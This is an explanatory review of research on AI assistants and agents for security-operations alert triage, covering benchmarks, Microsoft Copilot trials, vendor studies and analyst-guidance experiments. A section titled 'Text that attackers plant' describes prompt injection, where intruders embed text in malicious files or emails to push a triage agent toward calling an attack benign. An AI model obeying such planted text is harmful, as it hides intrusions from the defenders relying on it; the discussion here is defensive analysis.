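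One of the eight attacks closely resembles the clerk's invoice. It begins with a document containing a macro and uses PowerShell to install a backdoor, a program that lets the attacker return. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.754 on it. No model scored above 0.506 on the hardest attack, an intrusion that a human operator directed over about eight hours. The evidence left by an intruder who improvises may be harder to connect than the evidence left by a malicious document, but with eight attacks this is only a guess.

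Wu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty was understanding the database well enough to write valid queries. Many of the failures had little to do with security knowledge. Across models, the share of database queries that succeeded had a correlation of 0.86 with the score, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. In triage, an agent that searches the wrong table may find nothing and report that there was nothing to find. Scores rose steeply between 5 and 15 steps and then levelled off. Letting GPT-4o retry up to three times raised its score from 0.354 to 0.563, but it retried only when the scorer marked its answer wrong, and an agent working on a live alert doesn't get that feedback.

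*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike, tested how well models interpret evidence they are given. For the malware test, CrowdStrike ran malicious programs in a sandbox and recorded what they did, and models answered 609 multiple-choice questions about the recordings. Each question has up to ten options, several of which may be correct, and a model scores only if it picks every correct option and no others. The models got between 23% and 34% of the questions right. On a second test, about reports describing attackers and their methods, they got between 43% and 53%.

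These scores look worse than they are because the marking is all-or-nothing. If errors on different options were independent, a model that judged each option correctly 90% of the time would get a ten-option question right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). SentinelOne's *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)* gives random-guessing scores of 0.63% on the malware test and 1.7% on the other, so the models interpreted much of the material correctly. A single wrong option can still matter in practice, for example if it concerns whether the program steals passwords.

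Shortening the recordings made no difference to the malware scores, which suggests that the models had trouble interpreting the evidence rather than handling its length. Extended reasoning before answering also helped models less than it does in mathematics and programming. These results are again for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

Neither benchmark measures how often an AI calls an attack benign. Every question in ExCyTIn-Bench concerns a real attack, and every recording in the malware test comes from a malicious program. A model that labelled everything malicious would score no worse for it, but an analyst needs to know how it behaves on a queue of almost entirely harmless alerts.

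Two newer benchmarks are closer to analysts' actual work. In one of them, *SecRespond* (2026), agents investigate a simulated network after a break-in and write an incident report, which a language model grades against a list of things it should contain. This method is good at catching omissions, but it may be worse at catching false statements if the grader looks only for the items on the list.

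The security vendor Simbian published the other one in 2026. It tests threat hunting, in which the agent searches the logs for signs of an attack without an alert to start from. To pass, a model must find at least half of the evidence for each of 13 kinds of attacker behaviour, such as stealing passwords or moving between machines. Simbian calls this the minimum for working without supervision. No model passed, and the best one reached the mark on five of the 13. Triage should be easier, since an alert gives the agent a starting point, but the result suggests that agents may miss intrusions that trigger no alert.

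Simbian, which also sells a product that does this work, told SecurityBrief that it achieves 95% accuracy in customers' live environments with the right software around the model. That may be true, but when attacks are rare, a tool can be 95% accurate and still miss every attack.

### Rare attacks and missing context

These systems probably make more errors on new or rare attacks, which give them few examples to learn from. As described above, Guided Response groups together rules with fewer than ten alerts. Its decision trees have a similar limitation, because they stop dividing a group of past incidents once it is small enough. Microsoft tries stopping points of 5, 10 and 15 incidents and keeps the settings that give the best overall score.

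With a stopping point of 15, a group of three attacks and nine harmless incidents would stay together. The tree would then grade any new incident in that group as harmless, because harmless incidents outnumber attacks three to one. Microsoft also tries a setting that gives more weight to the rarer grades, which makes missing an attack this way less likely. But getting three rare attacks wrong hardly changes the overall score, so tuning does little to favour settings that get them right.

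Freitas and Gharib say that the system makes recommendations only for existing detection rules and does not address zero-day attacks, which exploit flaws that nobody has yet fixed. They also found that the lists of similar incidents were worse for small organisations, which have little history, and for incidents with hundreds of alerts, which are rare. A large incident is more likely to be a serious intrusion, so the lists may be weakest when the analyst most needs them.

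Agents do depend on detection rules, though they don't depend on precedents in this way. Wu and colleagues removed the alert tables from their database to imitate an attack that the rules had missed, leaving only the raw logs. GPT-4o's score fell from 0.260 to 0.213. When the agent had to search 44 days of logs instead of the period around one attack, removing the alerts lowered its score from 0.248 to 0.184. These scores are old and their absolute values mean little now, but the pattern probably still holds, because alerts mark a few important events among very many ordinary ones. Without them, the agent has more to search and fewer clues.

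Missing context causes errors on common alerts too. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), an interview study of people who work in SOCs, describes how analysts have to compare alerts with information about the organisation's machines, past events and known threats. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from a university's SOC, where two of them worked as analysts. The two built an AI assistant based on what they saw there. To triage a typical alert, an analyst looked up the outside address in threat intelligence services, searched the logs for the university address that had contacted it, used an internal tool to find which device had that university address at the time, and then used another to find the device's owner.

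A general-purpose product can do the first two steps almost anywhere. The last two rely on systems that the university maintains, so the product can't do them unless somebody connects it to those systems. Without that connection, the AI's data might show that a machine contacted a suspicious server but not that the machine belongs to a researcher who studies malware. Banstola and colleagues also found that triage relied on analysts' knowledge of the organisation's users and recurring alerts, and some of that knowledge may not be written down.

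The direction of the error depends on what information the AI lacks. If it lacks the innocent explanation, it will tend to raise a false alarm, as it would in the clerk's case if the macro was genuine but the AI had no record of it. If it lacks evidence of harm, such as the scheduled task, it will tend to call an attack benign. Connecting the AI to a list of approved software fixes the first problem but may worsen the second, because the AI can then mistake an attack for an approved program it resembles.

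### Text that attackers plant

Attackers can also cause errors deliberately. A language model receives its instructions and its evidence as text in the same prompt, and attackers write some of that evidence, such as the contents of a malicious file or email. They can therefore include text meant to influence the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is a known weakness of language models that read outside material.

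The risk differs between the three kinds of system. Guided Response's recommender works on columns of numbers, so an attacker can't give it instructions. But an attacker who knew which kinds of incident analysts usually close could try to imitate them. Summaries and agents are more exposed because they read names, commands and messages. In an agent like the one Eilertsen and colleagues built, planted text that distorted the summary would also distort the verdict, because the verdict depends only on the summary.

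Measurement of this is at an early stage. *OpenSec* (2026) tests incident response agents on adversarial evidence and measures how soon they first act to contain an attack, how often they act against something harmless, and how often planted text influences their actions. ExCyTIn-Bench and CyberSOCEval don't test resistance to planted text, so a model could do well on both and still be easy to mislead.

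Text that an intruder plants to mislead the AI could hide attacks while barely changing the AI's average accuracy. Suppose a queue of 1,000 alerts contains ten attacks, and the AI recognises nine of them. If planted text changed two of those nine verdicts from malicious to benign, accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points, but recall would drop from 90% to 70%. Ordinary errors affect harmless alerts as well as attacks, whereas an intruder who wants to stay hidden has reason to plant text only where there is an attack.

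The assistant that Banstola and colleagues built can only read data, so a faulty run can't change anything in the university's systems. It could still wrongly label a threat benign, but it saves a screenshot of each page it looks up, so the analyst also has the evidence in its original wording.

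## Trials of AI summaries and recommended responses: speed, completeness and accuracy

Guidance that contains errors can still help analysts if they learn more from it than they would have found on their own in the same time. Microsoft tested this for Security Copilot in two randomised trials (Edelman, Bono and colleagues, *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, 2024). It assigned Copilot at random, so the people who had it were unlikely to be better at the job to begin with.

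The first trial, in October 2023, involved 149 novices, whom Microsoft paid at rates for basic IT skills. The second ended in January 2024 and involved 147 security professionals from a staffing agency that serves large companies, 110 of whom had at least five years' experience. In both trials, half the participants used Defender XDR with Copilot and half used it without.

Microsoft staged two attacks in the test environment. In one, an intruder moved between machines, ran PowerShell scripts and spread ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. In the other, a fraudster took over a mailbox, sent emails from it to trick people into paying, and deleted the sent copies. Participants wrote a summary and answered multiple-choice questions about the attacker's scripts, the facts of the incident and the right response.

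Both incidents were attacks, and none of the four tasks involved deciding whether an incident was malicious. The trials therefore can't show whether Copilot makes analysts miss more intrusions or fewer. Microsoft has run a trial in which participants did give verdicts, but on emails that users had reported as suspicious (Bono, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, 2025).

### Accuracy in the Copilot trials

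| Average score | Novices with Copilot | Novices without | Professionals with Copilot | Professionals without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script analysis (of 5) | 3.84 | 2.87 | 3.97 | 3.54 |
| Incident report (of 5) | 3.59 | 2.88 | 3.13 | 3.15 |
| Choosing a response (of 5) | 3.87 | 2.70 | 2.97 | 2.95 |
| All questions (of 15) | 9.67 | 7.15 | 9.74 | 9.07 |
| Key facts in the summary (of 15) | 10.61 | 5.89 | 6.95 | 4.67 |

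Copilot helped novices on every task. On the questions, they improved most at choosing a response, scoring 43% higher. Professionals scored 12% higher on script analysis but did no better on the other two sets of questions. Their overall score was 7% higher (p = 0.04, meaning that a difference this large would occur about 4% of the time if Copilot had no effect).

That 7% is a little odd, because the professionals' gains on the three sets of questions add up to 0.43 points, but their overall gain is 0.67. Edelman and colleagues don't explain the difference. Perhaps people who skipped a set counted as zero in the total but were left out of that set's average. The researchers also excluded anyone who scored below random guessing, but don't say how many they excluded from each group. In any case, the evidence that Copilot makes experienced analysts more accurate comes mostly from the script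 questions.

Script analysis is the task closest to the clerk's alert, where the best evidence was an encoded PowerShell command, so even a 12% gain could be useful. But the participants were asked about a particular script, whereas the analyst with the clerk's alert has to realise that the command needs decoding. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks matched Copilot's features more closely than real work would.

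They also suggest that professionals gained less because they started from a higher level. That explanation doesn't fit the response questions very well. Without Copilot, professionals scored 2.95 and novices 2.70, so both had plenty of room to improve. If the two trials used the same questions, novices with Copilot did much better than professionals with Copilot.

One explanation is that novices followed Copilot's recommendations, which were mostly right, while professionals relied on their own judgement. Relying on their own judgement would be the opposite of automation bias, and would have lowered the professionals' scores. Another is that the professionals disagreed with Microsoft's answer key, since experienced people can reasonably differ about whether to isolate a machine before resetting a password. The white paper doesn't report how often either group followed a recommendation, so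 it's hard to choose between them.

The comparison may also overstate Copilot's benefit. All the professionals had Defender and half also had Copilot, but none had their usual tools. In the group without Copilot, an analyst who normally decodes scripts with another tool would have been slower and less accurate than usual.

### Completeness of the summaries

Before the trial, Microsoft's security experts listed 15 key facts that a summary of the incident should contain. A language model then counted how many appeared in each participant's summary. Professionals with Copilot included 6.95 on average, 49% more than the 4.67 included by those without it.

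The average summary written with Copilot left out eight of the 15 facts, compared with ten for the average summary written without it. Microsoft's marketing still cites this result as "ensuring critical details were not missed".

A more serious gap in the grading was that Microsoft didn't ask the language model to look for claims unsupported by the evidence. Suppose one analyst's summary of the clerk's incident has six correct facts, and another's has seven but falsely says the laptop is already isolated. The second summary would get the higher score, although a colleague who believed it might leave the intruder connected. An AI tool that invented details could therefore still raise completeness scores.

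Participants with Copilot could paste its summary into their own, so the score partly measures Copilot's writing. Novices with Copilot included more facts than professionals with Copilot, perhaps because the novices pasted the whole text while the professionals cut it down. Even without Copilot, novices included more facts than professionals. People with no security training seem unlikely to have understood the attack better, so the number of facts is probably a poor measure of understanding.

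The Google study of incident summaries used a better test, because people compared the summaries and could check the details of each incident. Fifteen analysts wrote summaries, half from a blank page and half from a draft by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. Two other analysts then compared the AI-assisted summaries with the originals written at the time of the incident. Kramer and colleagues report that these reviewers preferred the AI-assisted summary in 77% of comparisons and the original in 11%.

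Some of that preference may have nothing to do with AI. The original authors wrote during ordinary work, whereas the participants knew they were in a study of summaries. Still, it is encouraging that analysts edited the drafts into good summaries, given how many faults the model's unedited summaries contained. Like the study's other results, though, this applies to incidents that people had already investigated.

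### Speed, and how much time people thought they had saved

Edelman and colleagues estimated how long people without Copilot would have needed to be as accurate as the people who had it. Many novices without Copilot seem to have given up and guessed, which is quick, so comparing the two groups' actual times would have understated the time that Copilot saved.

The researchers first used the group without Copilot to work out how time rose with accuracy. Suppose that people in this group who scored 9 took 40 minutes on average and those who scored 10 took 46. If the Copilot group scored 10 on average in 38 minutes, the researchers would compare 38 with 46 and report a saving of 17%, even if the average person without Copilot scored 9 and took only two minutes longer. This adjustment is fair if more time would have made people more accurate. It is less fair if the slower people scored higher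 because they knew more or tried harder. For example, another six minutes may not help someone who can't read PowerShell.

| Estimated time saved with Copilot | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Script analysis | 22.0% | 10.1% (not significant) |
| Incident report | 16.7% | 20.5% |
| Summary | 28.5% (weakly significant) | 46.2% |
| Choosing a response | 19.2% (not significant) | −26.3% |
| All tasks | 25.9% | 23.1% |

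The white paper's text gives slightly different figures for professionals, including 22% for all tasks and 39% for summaries. In both sets, the professionals saved the most time on writing.

Professionals took 26% longer to choose a response when they had Copilot. Edelman and colleagues attribute this partly to loading time, as Copilot often took more than 20 seconds to open and this was by far the shortest task. A 20-second delay would account for the whole increase if the task took about 75 seconds without Copilot, which seems possible, though they don't report how long it took. Reading a recommendation also takes time, and a professional who already knows what to do gains little from it. A delay of this size would hardly matter in a real attack if the recommendation were good.

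The novices with Copilot thought it had saved them 38 minutes on average, but the group without it finished only five minutes later. Part of the gap may come from the people who gave up, because novices estimating how long the work would take without Copilot might have imagined finishing it properly. Edelman and colleagues also suggest this explanation, but still conclude that users sharply overestimated the savings.

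Although 93% of the professionals agreed that Copilot had improved the quality of their work, their accuracy hadn't changed on two of the three sets of questions. A security team that decides whether to keep an AI tool by asking its analysts could therefore easily make the wrong decision.

Copilot also made novices feel more capable. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who used it rated their feeling of inadequacy at 32, compared with 52 for those without it, and they felt less uncertain. Their greater confidence was justified in this trial because their answers were better, but it would be dangerous if Copilot gave them a wrong answer.

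### Copilot in live operations

Outside staged attacks, Microsoft's main figure for the effect of adopting Security Copilot is a 30% reduction in mean time to resolution, the average time it takes to close an incident. Microsoft's researchers calculated it from records of live operations in a November 2024 study, although *From Alert Fatigue to Proactive Defense*, a Microsoft marketing document, describes it as something that organisations using the tool "report". The researchers found the reduction in the third month after adoption and no statistically significant effect in the first two.

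The researchers acknowledge that they can't show Copilot caused the shorter resolution times, because there were factors they couldn't observe. The organisations chose whether to adopt Copilot, and one that buys a new AI tool may also be hiring analysts, rewriting its detection rules or replacing a weak manager. Any of these could shorten resolution times after a couple of months. It's also possible that analysts need two months to learn to use the tool well.

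Even if Copilot did cause incidents to be closed faster, they may not have been closed correctly. Suppose a team handles 100 incidents. Harmless ones take 30 minutes each, and the five real attacks take five hours each, because someone has to isolate machines and look for other victims. The average is 43.5 minutes. Now suppose a faulty AI tool labels all five attacks as harmless, and the team accepts this and closes each one after 30 minutes. The average falls to 30 minutes, a reduction of 31%, although nobody is working faster and the team has missed every attack.

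The example shows that average resolution time can improve greatly even when accuracy falls disastrously. Attacks take much longer to resolve than harmless incidents, so each missed attack lowers the average. There is no evidence that this happened to Microsoft's customers.

A follow-up paper, *Generative AI in Live Operations* (Bono, Grana and colleagues, 2025), came closer to measuring accuracy by examining how often organisations reopened incidents. An analyst might reopen an incident after discovering that the first verdict was wrong, so fewer reopened incidents could mean fewer mistakes. The researchers found 68% fewer reopened incidents with Copilot, and also fewer alerts per incident (about 23% fewer, according to Microsoft's marketing document). Both effects weakened when the researchers filtered the data differently, and the organisations had again chosen whether to adopt the tool.

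Analysts who close incidents correctly should reopen fewer of them. But by this measure, a mistake that nobody discovers, such as closing an alert about an intruder who stays quiet, also counts as a success. A persuasive but wrong explanation could even reduce the number reopened by discouraging analysts from reconsidering.

The fall in alerts per incident is just as ambiguous. Microsoft interprets it as a sign that analysts with Copilot stop attacks earlier, before they trigger more alerts. But Defender doesn't merge closed incidents with new ones, so wrongly dismissing an attack early could also lower the number. If an analyst closes the clerk's alert by mistake after five minutes, the next alert from the attack may go into a separate incident, leaving the first with only one alert.

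Bono and colleagues also found that organisations with Copilot were quicker to classify data loss alerts, which warn that sensitive files may be leaving the organisation, and to resolve conflicts between device settings. The objection about speed also applies to the data loss alerts, but less to the device settings, because it is usually obvious when a conflict hasn't been resolved.

### The Cloud Security Alliance study

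*Beyond the Hype* (2025), a study by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, measures analysts' judgement more directly. It compared analysts who used an AI agent from Dropzone AI with analysts who investigated by hand. The Alliance randomly assigned the 148 participants, who worked in SOCs or incident response, to the two groups.

Each participant investigated two simulated alerts. One concerned public access to a storage area on Amazon's cloud service, and the other failed logins to accounts in Microsoft Entra, which manages users' identities. The manual group worked with Amazon's GuardDuty and Microsoft's Sentinel, two standard security tools. Neither alert came from an endpoint, so analysts did not have to interpret process records like those in the clerk's case.

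Participants counted as accurate if they correctly judged whether the investigation required further action. According to the Alliance's *SOC Analyst Fatigue* (2025), 97% of the Dropzone group judged the storage alert correctly, compared with 68% of the manual group. On the login alert, the figures were 85% and 63%. These differences are much larger than the professionals' gains with Copilot.

Other accounts of the study give different numbers. The Alliance's press release (2025) gives the gains as 22% in the first scenario and 29% in the second, the reverse of what the article's figures imply. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) puts the manual group's accuracy at 86% and 81%, which would reduce the gains to 11 and 4 percentage points. The lower figures of 68% and 63% are probably correct, because only they fit the Alliance's headline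 claim of 22–29%.

Dropzone gives the same lower figures in its own marketing, where it also says that it commissioned the study (Dropzone AI, *What 148 SOC Analysts Actually Think About AI SOC Agents*). The Alliance describes Dropzone as a corporate member that supports the project but has no influence over its content, and says that the Alliance's own research analysts interpreted the data. That gives some protection against bias in the analysis, but a sponsor can still benefit from the choice of task, for example if the alerts happen to be ones that its product handles well.

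The meaning of "accurate" here depends on the type of alert. Dropzone AI explains that both alerts had already passed a first triage, and according to the report, as quoted by Virtualization Review, the study focused on cases where people have to validate a malicious finding. The right answer was therefore probably that further action was needed. If so, an analyst who asked for further action on every alert would have scored 100%. The same analyst would almost always be wrong in an ordinary queue, where nearly every alert is harmless.

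This objection doesn't explain the whole gain. If action was the right answer to both alerts, about a third of the manual group closed an alert they should have pursued, which is how intrusions get missed. The Dropzone group did this much less often. But an agent biased towards calling alerts malicious would produce the same result, and only a test that included harmless alerts could show how many false alarms it raises.

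Analysts also worked faster with the agent. Dropzone AI reports that they averaged 58 minutes on the storage alert, compared with 105 without the agent, and 30 minutes on the login alert, compared with 78. These figures are easier to interpret than the resolution times from live operations, because the Alliance also measured accuracy on the same investigations and found that it rose.

To measure completeness, the Alliance scored each investigation against seven criteria from experts' model answers. From the first alert to the second, completeness fell by 29% in the manual group and 16% in the Dropzone group. The Alliance attributes both declines to fatigue, but two investigations are far less work than a full shift, and the second alert may have been harder to document. The difference between the groups is better evidence than either decline alone, since both groups investigated the same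 two alerts.

The Alliance also treats the length of participants' notes as a sign of rigour. This is reasonable for participants who write all their own notes, but less convincing for those whose tool writes reports, since they can produce a long, detailed account without checking it.

Both groups rated their confidence at 3.6 to 3.7 out of 4. Virtualization Review takes this as a sign that analysts weren't relying too much on the AI. But the manual group was just as confident and got about a third of its answers wrong, so confidence wasn't a good guide to accuracy. To find out whether analysts rely too much on an AI tool, researchers need to see what analysts do when the tool is wrong.

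### How wrong guidance would change the results

Microsoft's white paper and the Alliance's published accounts of its study don't mention any deliberate errors in the guidance, though Copilot and Dropzone presumably made some mistakes. In the Dropzone group, 15% of analysts misjudged the login alert. They may have followed a wrong conclusion from the tool or rejected a right one, and the two problems call for opposite remedies.

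The effect of guidance on accuracy depends on both kinds of case:

accuracy with guidance = p × R + (1 − p) × W

Here p is the share of cases in which the guidance is right, R is the analysts' accuracy in those cases, and W is their accuracy when the guidance is wrong. Only real attacks can be missed intrusions, so for that outcome p is the tool's recall. A trial in which the guidance is nearly always right measures R but provides almost no data on W.

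Suppose analysts find 80% of attacks unaided and 97% of those that an AI tool correctly calls malicious. Suppose also that the tool's recall is 81%, as it was for Microsoft's Guided Response in its best region. If analysts check carefully enough to find 70% of the attacks that the tool calls harmless, they will find 92% of attacks overall (0.81 × 0.97 + 0.19 × 0.70). If they usually accept the tool's verdict and find only 10% of the attacks it misses, they will find 80% overall, the same as without the tool, and with a lower-recall tool they would find fewer.

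The values of p in these trials are out of date as well. The Copilot trials used the late-2023 version of the product, and the Alliance tested Dropzone in the summer of 2025. Current models probably make fewer mistakes, which raises p. But analysts who rarely see a mistake may check less, which would lower W. The trials also gave everyone the same combination of verdicts, summaries and suggestions, so they can't show whether analysts would do better with only a list of evidence to check. Other experiments have tested that.

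## Guidance on where to look, without a verdict

Guidance can be a verdict, such as "This alert is benign", or a step for gathering evidence, such as "Check whether anyone has signed in to the clerk's account from a new country". An analyst given a step still has to decide what the result means. Commercial tools usually give both, along with recommended responses like those in the Copilot trials. Researchers have tested steps without verdicts, mostly with junior analysts and non-experts, but didn't directly compare the two in these experiments.

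Suggested steps can prevent missed intrusions by pointing junior analysts to evidence they wouldn't think to look for. A useless step wastes only a minute or so, but a missing one is more dangerous because an analyst who completes the list and finds nothing may close the alert without seeing the decisive evidence.

### What junior analysts leave out

The most detailed evidence comes from a commercial SOC in Eindhoven that recruits cybersecurity students as junior analysts. Kersten, Mulders and colleagues (2023) worked with a commercial SOC to develop a four-stage process for investigating alerts, which they tested with ten junior analysts in *'Give Me Structure'*. Each stage covers one kind of information:

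1. Relevance indicators: what the detection rule looks for, how specific it is, and whether the machine is one the SOC is responsible for.
2. Additional alerts: earlier alerts from the same rule, and other alerts involving the same machines at around the same time.
3. Contextual information: the related logs, what the machine is for, and how it normally behaves.
4. Attack evidence: how the suspected attack works, whether the outside address is known to be malicious, and whether the attack succeeded.

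Following the process multiplied the odds of a correct verdict by 2.67, an increase of 167%. For an analyst who is right 80% of the time, the odds would rise from 4 to 1 to 10.7 to 1, or about 91% correct. This figure combines verdicts on attacks and on harmless activity, so it doesn't show how many fewer attacks analysts would miss.

Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, studied what analysts do when they are not told to follow the process. They asked five junior analysts, who had each worked at the SOC for about three months, to think aloud while investigating alerts. Two analysts investigated each of 200 alerts, for a total of 400 investigations. Of the 200 alerts, 22 came from ten attacks that the researchers had replayed into the SOC's systems as recorded network traffic. The rest were real alerts about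 harmless activity or failed attacks.

The analysts gathered contextual information in 97% of investigations, but each of the other three kinds in only about half. They often relied on memory, for instance saying that an alert was common, and almost never looked up how often it had fired before. This habit could be dangerous with the clerk's alert, since an analyst who remembers the finance macro might dismiss the malicious invoice as another case of it.

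### A panel of ready-made queries

The researchers then added a panel to the SOC's log search system, with a tab for each of the four kinds of information. The panel fills in simple facts about the detection rule and offers ready-made queries, such as one for previous alerts of the same type. Analysts can take notes and tick off each item, and a light turns green when they complete a tab. The panel gives no verdict. It also uses no AI, so the study tests the effect of suggested steps but not how well a language model would choose them.

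About a year after the first experiment, four new junior analysts used the panel in 36 investigations of 18 of the original alerts. "Critical" alerts in this table are those the analysts should have escalated as successful attacks.

| | Critical, no panel | Critical, panel | Other, no panel | Other, panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathered relevance indicators | 80% | 100% | 49% | 100% |
| Gathered additional alerts | 50% | 100% | 48% | 75% |
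| Gathered contextual information | 98% | 95% | 97% | 94% |
| Gathered attack evidence | 89% | 100% | 54% | 69% |
| Median number of actions | 8 | 5.5 | 4 | 4 |

On critical alerts, analysts with the panel gathered a wider range of information in fewer actions. On other alerts they also gathered more, but in no fewer actions, and the simplest investigations could take longer. One analyst found that an attacker had never managed to connect, which was enough to dismiss the alert, but still researched the attacker's address. Kersten and colleagues suggest automating trivial alerts for this reason. The extra checking could still be worthwhile if it sometimes stops an analyst from dismissing a real attack too early, but nearly all of it is done on harmless alerts.

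The definition of "relevant information" in these results is generous. An analyst who mentioned a single item from a category was credited with gathering that category, whether or not the item mattered to the case. The researchers also told the analysts to use the panel, so it isn't surprising that they looked at all its tabs.

The fall in the number of actions is harder to interpret. The paper treats fewer actions as faster work, but it counts only actions that analysts mentioned aloud and doesn't report how long they took. Some actions may have disappeared because the panel fetched the information itself, which would be a benefit but little evidence of how well the analysts reasoned. The two groups were also different people, and they weren't randomly assigned. Although the paper describes a comparison on the same alerts, its percentages for analysts without the panel cover all 400 earlier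 investigations.

The paper doesn't report how many verdicts were right in either experiment. It therefore shows that the panel changed what analysts looked at, but not that they missed fewer attacks.

### Whether the verdicts improved

Two other experiments with the same panel did measure verdicts. *A Security Alert Investigation Tool Supporting Tier 1 Analysts* (Kersten, Darré and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which four of the SOC's analysts investigated ten alerts each and got 36 of 40 right. Three of the four errors were missed attacks, and the panel contributed to one of them.

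In that case, the panel's query for surrounding activity covered only 30 minutes on either side of the alert. The analyst saw nothing relevant in the half hour after the alert and concluded that the alert was harmless, but the relevant activity fell outside the window. All four analysts had changed the time range while investigating other alerts, so the analyst knew how to look further, but the default made it easy to stop. The researchers kept the 60-minute setting because senior analysts considered it reasonable.

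One such case shows that a preset query can contribute to an analyst missing an attack. But 40 investigations without a comparison group can't show how often this happens, or whether the panel prevents more misses than it causes.

The second experiment had a proper comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned cybersecurity students to investigate three alerts with or without the panel, after training both groups in the four-stage process. They analysed results from 54 students.

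| Correct verdicts | With panel (24 students) | Without panel (30 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Failed scan (harmless) | 87.5% | 76.7% |
| Malware contacting its server (attack) | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Suspicious web request (harmless) | 62.5% | 36.7% |

Students with the panel did better on both harmless alerts but worse on the attack. Eight of the 24 students with the panel missed the attack, compared with five of the 30 without it. None of these differences is statistically significant. However, the panel group was more likely to answer "harmless" on each of the three alerts, so the panel may have made students more willing to dismiss alerts without making them better at telling attacks from harmless activity. That would improve accuracy in an ordinary queue, where most alerts are harmless, but analysts would miss more intrusions.

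Kersten and colleagues suggest a more favourable explanation, in which students in the panel group understood the events better but were unsure what the SOC considered worth escalating. Of the eight students who missed the attack with the panel, five had correctly noted that the attacker connected to the victim's machine, compared with one of the five who missed it without the panel. The explanation is plausible, since the students had only just learned the process. But it also shows the limit of guidance that only points to evidence, because an analyst can find the important fact and still draw the wrong conclusion from it.

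### One list and two attacks

The clerk's alert shows how a sensible list can fail. Suppose an AI tool suggests four steps whenever Word starts PowerShell, based on the most common attack of this type. In that attack, the command downloads a program that creates a scheduled task to keep itself running.

In a rarer attack, the command fetches a script that runs in memory and saves nothing to disk. The script copies the passwords stored in the clerk's browser, sends them to the attacker and stops. Fifty minutes later, the attacker uses one to sign in to the clerk's email from another country. An analyst opens the alert that afternoon.

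| Suggested step | Common attack | Rarer attack |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the command and look up the server | Unknown server, registered last week | File-sharing service that the company uses |
| Look for new programs on the laptop | One, downloaded by PowerShell | None |
| Look for new scheduled tasks | One, created two minutes later | None |
| Look for other alerts within 30 minutes | One, about the new program | None |

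The list works well for the common attack. Even an analyst who didn't understand the decoded command would probably find the program or the task. With the rarer attack, three of the four steps turn up nothing, and the first turns up something that looks innocent because the finance macro also fetches files from that service. A careful analyst would still ask what this particular file was, but a hurried one might decide that four apparently clean results were enough.

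Checking recent sign-ins to the clerk's account would settle the case. Those records are in the identity system, but every step on the list concerns the laptop or its alerts. Widening the 30-minute window wouldn't help unless the foreign sign-in had also triggered an alert.

This list could still reduce the total number of missed intrusions. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 attacks trigger the alert over several years, 95 of the common kind and five of the rarer one. Without the list, junior analysts catch 76 of the common attacks and three of the rarer ones. With it, they catch 90 of the common attacks but only one of the rarer ones. Total misses fall from 21 to nine, but misses of the rarer attack rise from two to four. A small trial could easily overlook this problem, because ten of these attacks chosen at random would have a nearly 60% chance of including none of the rarer kind.

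Adding sign-ins to the list would fix this example, but each addition makes every investigation longer, and some other attack will need a different query. A better design might base the next step on the results so far. For instance, if a suspicious script left nothing on the laptop, the tool could suggest checking the user's accounts.

### Steps that people write down

Security teams have long used written lists of this kind, called playbooks, to guide their response to particular incidents. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2022), in *How Ready is Your Ready?*, asked 12 employees of two organisations to write two playbooks each, using two frameworks backed by the US government. One covered password guessing and the other misuse of a valid account. Experts judged that 11 of the 24 playbooks were not detailed enough to use in a real incident.

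Seven playbooks left out necessary steps, which one expert called "implied" tasks. For example, one playbook dealt with a decoy account that nobody should normally use. It didn't tell the analyst to find out where a login came from, or whether an administrator was just keeping the account active. An experienced analyst would probably check both, but a novice following the playbook might not.

The researchers then tested two of the highest-rated playbooks at one of the organisations, using staged attacks that the staff didn't know were coming. In the first exercise, which simulated password guessing, two technicians who each had more than 11 years' experience both spotted the attack within 12 minutes and traced it within another hour. They mostly credited their own experience. One said consulting the playbook "just slowed me down", and the other had to search the web for commands it left out.

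A junior technician with the same playbook missed the alert at least 19 times over 14 days. The playbook didn't make clear what the alert would look like on the new dashboard, so the technician didn't reach the first step during that time. After noticing the attack, the technician read both playbooks to work out which one applied, and took four hours to find the cause. In a second exercise, which simulated account misuse, the same person noticed nothing for 11 days, and the researchers ended the test.

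AI guidance that appears beside an alert would solve part of this problem, because the analyst wouldn't have to choose the right playbook. It wouldn't help an analyst who never opened the alert, and it could be as vague as these playbooks. "Investigate the user's recent activity" is useful to someone who knows which logs to search and what an abnormal result looks like, but a junior analyst may need the query itself and an example of an abnormal result.

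After the two failures, the organisation added exact commands, click-by-click instructions, summaries and lists of whom to inform. It also encouraged junior staff to ask senior colleagues for help. In a third exercise, two junior technicians noticed the account misuse within five minutes and dealt with it in 90 and 104 minutes. One was the person who had failed twice, and may have benefited from practice. The other had joined two weeks earlier and hadn't taken part in the earlier exercises, so practice is a less complete explanation. But Stevens and colleagues can't separate the effect of the detailed steps from that of the mentoring or recent training, and two successes are weak evidence for a general claim.

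### Steps learned from past investigations

A tool could also learn which evidence to suggest from what analysts looked at in past investigations. Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025) built a prototype of this kind, *ContextBuddy*, at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They didn't have suitable records of real investigations, so they used simulated analysts, programs that learn by trial and error.

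Each simulated analyst starts with a few facts about a network event and can request further groups of facts, such as packet counts or details of the data sent. When it stops, a separate statistical model classifies the event from the information collected. The simulated analyst earns points for correct and confident answers, and loses points for wrong answers, repeated requests or answering without requesting anything. The scoring doesn't distinguish a missed attack from a false alarm, although a real SOC would care much more about the missed attack.

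ContextBuddy then learns to imitate the sequences of requests. In the version that worked best, one neural network generates sequences and improves until a second network can hardly tell them apart from the simulated analysts' own. Given a new alert, ContextBuddy suggests the groups of information it predicts will lead to a correct, confident answer. It can only choose from a fixed set of groups, so it could never suggest the sign-in records in the clerk's case if they weren't in that set.

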